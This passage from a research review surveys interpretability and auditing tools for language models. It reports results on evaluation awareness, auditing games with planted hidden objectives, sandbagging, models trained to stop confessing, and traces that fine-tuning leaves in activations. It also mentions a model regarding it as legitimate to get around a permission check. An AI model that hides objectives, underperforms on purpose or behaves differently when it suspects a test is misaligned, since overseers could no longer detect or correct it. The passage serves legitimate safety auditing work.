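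This is a fair limit on what CHIVE can show, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Saying that a model behaved well because it suspected a test implies that it would have behaved differently otherwise, so detecting the suspicion establishes only half of the claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have reasonable evidence that they can detect it. They took NLA descriptions of 50 tokens from each of many Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts and counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test. Evaluations showed suspicion more often than real use did, even when Opus had hardly ever mentioned being tested. Rewriting the scenarios to be more realistic lowered the rate. Only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work showed suspicion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

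A model with a known, planted form of this awareness would allow a more direct check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* builds such a model and asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers ask with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

Anthropic uses readings like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes on the testing of new models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss this practice in a post accompanying their paper. The behaviours described in system cards are more sophisticated than most of those in CHIVE and may be easier to read from hidden states. The cards often describe what a model believed, for instance that it regarded getting around a permission check as legitimate. But a reader will find this reassuring only if it implies that the model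 would have respected the check if it had thought getting around it was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on tests with known answers.

They also point out that most case studies in system cards have no baseline in which someone reads only the transcript, so readers usually cannot tell how much of a conclusion came from the tool. Adding this baseline would take little effort and would not require knowing what the model really believed.

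## Finding hidden behaviours in trained models

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a behaviour that it does not disclose, and an investigator has to identify the behaviour. Researchers use these games to measure a tool's uplift, meaning how much it helps the investigator. Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift on natural behaviours, which nobody planted, and consider it unclear whether success in the games carries over to them.

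### A hidden objective and a search of the training data

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). SAEs were among the methods that worked. Szablewski and colleagues describe teams identifying the objective by checking which features were active.

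Semantic search was a good baseline. It returns the training documents closest in meaning to a query, even if they use different words, and it uses no internal signals from the model. Once a search returns documents about reward models' mistakes, the investigator is close to identifying the hidden behaviour.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave the same game to a language model agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be inflated. In a transcript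 Anthropic published, the agent's report mentions more than 630 references to fictional studies in the training data.

An outside auditor may not have the training data, which semantic search requires. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural-language autoencoders were better than baselines at discovering the root cause of this model's behaviour, and could do so without the data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, about models that underperform on purpose, in which investigators classified only one of five models correctly. In a later analysis, probes did significantly better than text-only methods.

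### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to compare tools on more than one model. They taught Llama 3.3 70B 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They used two methods of teaching each behaviour:

- Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
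- Document training used 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour as a trait of a fictional model, PRISM-4. The researchers then told Llama that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. They collected conversations in which a model had confessed, then used another model to rewrite the replies. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. A second method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it made confessions rarer. With two ways of teaching a behaviour and two ways of suppressing confessions, there are four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

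The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs per model, so each figure below comes from 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
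| Prefilling replies, writing the user's message or continuing raw text | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User's message, with another model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Raw text, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |

Chat alone did fairly well because some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies. The three best tools use no internal signals. Each has another model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs the target model on all of them and returns the results.

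The five white-box tools, which need access to the model's internals, were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. That average includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat on these models, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions helped most. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

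On transcript-trained models with SFT, success was about 34% with or without the white-box tools. On KTO models, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points after document training and 3.8 after transcript training. These changes are small, and each comes from only 14 models.

On the document-trained models with SFT, where white-box tools helped, the raw-text tool with generated prompts reached 86.6%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because an investigator can direct the prompt-generating tools with a hint and call them repeatedly, while the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools return one fixed analysis of 50 general prompts. Continuing raw text also suits models that learned from documents. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

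### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific laws. On the document-trained model with SFT, the investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. The active SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

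The SAE result is an improvement over chat, but other tools did better. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the prompt-generating text tools succeeded in 15 each. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, so the SAE result may be better than it would be on a new model.

None of the white-box tools helped to find another behaviour, in which the model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This clue led the investigator to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT.

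Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to help the investigator, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because a clue is much easier to recognise when you know the answer. For the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. Someone who knew the behaviour would see the connection, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They also misread text evidence. When Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, investigators took this for sycophancy.

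Other failures came from how the investigators spent their effort. They never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Investigators with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, which sent investigators after false leads.

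A stronger investigator than Haiku might use the same readings better.

### Retraining the model to reveal itself

An auditor with access to the weights can also try to train a model to disclose its hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made every copy describe its behaviour when asked. When they added the adapter to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool.

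Those comparison figures differ from the current AuditBench results, probably because Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained the KTO models. They had found that 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly trained the models to write the user's next message. The best text tool now scores 58.0%, so the adapter may not outperform it.

The adapter also produced false reports of deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models without that behaviour, compared with 33.0% of responses reporting it from two models that had it. On a reconstruction of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 for the unmodified model, but it never revealed the objective behind them.

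Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They train only a small share of the weights on examples of the behaviour, expecting a model that already has it to learn it sooner. For one Qwen model that sometimes pretends to have run code, training 5% of the weights on that behaviour produced 64% of the score that full training did. The figure was 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which a large search had never found in the model. An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before using this method, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with baselines in a realistic audit.

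### Subtracting the original model

Fine-tuning starts from an earlier model, which an auditor may be able to use for comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two hidden states at the middle layer:

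dⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

They turned dⱼ into words with the logit lens and a version of Patchscopes. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model answered unrelated prompts. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its difference vector decoded to words such as "cat" and "kitty", and when they added the vector, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about cat coffee.

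GPT-5 then investigated 33 fine-tuned models, including ones with false beliefs, secret words or a tendency to give harmful advice. Each query went to both the original and the fine-tuned model, so investigators without internal readings could also compare the two. Every investigator started with the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts.

| Investigator's information | Named the broad objective | Gave most of the details |
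|---|---|---|
| Text only, up to 50 further queries | 39% | 1% |
| Difference readings, no further queries | 82% | 24% |
| Difference readings, up to 5 further queries | 91% | 30% |

This is one of the clearest cases of an internal signal outperforming a text-only baseline. Investigators given the readings but no queries did better than text-only investigators given 50 queries. The text-only investigators did well only on the secret-word models, whose responses openly reveal that they are part of a guessing game.

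Minder and colleagues think the traces are so readable because the models overfitted. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by keeping baking active all the time, including on texts that have nothing to do with it. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned hidden state that lies along d with the corresponding part from the original model:

h′ = h_after − ((h_after − h_before)·d / ‖d‖²) d

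In all three models tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. In the third, replacing almost any direction made predictions somewhat worse, so the result on ordinary text was unclear.

The explanation also predicts that varied training leaves weaker traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the traces substantially. When ordinary texts and fine-tuning documents were mixed in equal numbers, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad objective. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The 91% is therefore good evidence that the method finds narrow training, but it may be weak evidence that the method would find behaviours a model acquires in ordinary training.

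### The same behaviour, trained seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models that show how far such results depend on the training method. Each model had one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers matched the models on how often they showed the behaviour, and nearly all were within six percentage points of a reference version.

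An investigator that read only samples of the models' output hardly ever identified the behaviour, except in one group of submarine models that the researchers excluded. Activation oracles, which here received the difference between each model's hidden states and those of the original model, led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. The internal readings therefore helped more than the text samples did, but this text baseline was weak because the investigator could not choose its own prompts.

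Oracle accuracy varied widely around the average. It was only 10.8% on models that had learned their behaviour during preference training, a normal stage of development in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also trained clean models from a different family to imitate the answers of the 61 models. Accuracy on these imitators was 16.3%, and it fell to 6.0% when the model they copied had learned its behaviour from extra preference training. An imitator learns from a model's ordinary answers, so it may not pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

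Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour, contrary to what Minder and colleagues found. In eight comparisons using oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The two studies used different data and measures, but the matching may also help explain the different results. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in a Llama model, so some of the traces may have weakened because the model had learned less.

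Shuffling the order of the training data hardly changed the scores, though the researchers checked this only for the cake models. The tools usually did worse without access to the original model. The main results exclude SAEs because they gave too little valid signal. All the models had about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these models and found, as in Pando's models, that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). They also advise against adding chat data by default, because in all six of their comparisons it made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, for instance by giving them a habit of using bullet points.

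In their own experiment, they used various training methods to plant biases about patients' race, gender or age in a medical question-answering model, producing 163 models. An auditing agent could question each model and read its reasoning, with or without a white-box tool. For the racial bias, SAE features, the Jacobian lens and honesty steering all helped. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without white-box tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias, so the tools' benefit may vary partly because some models' text already reveals more than others'.

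### Describing how two models differ

Developers often want to know what changed between two versions of a model without having a particular behaviour in mind. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding such changes in the models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts.

In the plain method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. The SAE method feeds the replies to a separate reader model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. These features come from the reader's hidden states, so the experiment tests SAEs as a way of analysing text and uses no internal signals from the two models being compared.

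Both methods produce statements such as "model A uses more tables". A judge checked each statement on 500 new pairs of replies:

frequency = pairs where the behaviour appears / all pairs
accuracy = pairs where the statement names the right model / pairs where the behaviour appears

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 3.4%) but was right for all 17 (an accuracy of 100%).

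Across three comparisons, the two methods' findings had similar accuracy and frequency, and language models rated them as similarly interesting. The plain method described behaviour more generally. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, the plain method reported the tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. The SAE method was better at detecting small details, such as extra mathematical notation, but only the plain method detected that the financial-advice model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

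Neither method revealed that one model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely affected its replies to these prompts. The model's hidden states might have helped, as they did with a similar secret in experiments by Cywiński and colleagues.

A feature that differs between two models may also have nothing to do with the behaviour an auditor cares about. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank features by their estimated effect on the output, using gradients much as the shortcut for activation patching does. For a feature with direction v, the estimate at each token of the prompt is

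effect ≈ −(g·v) × ((h − h̄)·v)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a reply a lower probability. The estimate is large when the feature is unusually active and would make the reply more likely. The researchers calculated the estimate for bad and good replies to the same prompt and took the difference. This method requires only one model.

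They tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health advice, which had become harmful more generally, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, they compared the top 100 features by estimated effect with the top 100 by difference in activation between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by effect changed the behaviour when used to steer models, and the average change was larger. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both cases, and adding it to an aligned model produced both kinds of bad behaviour.
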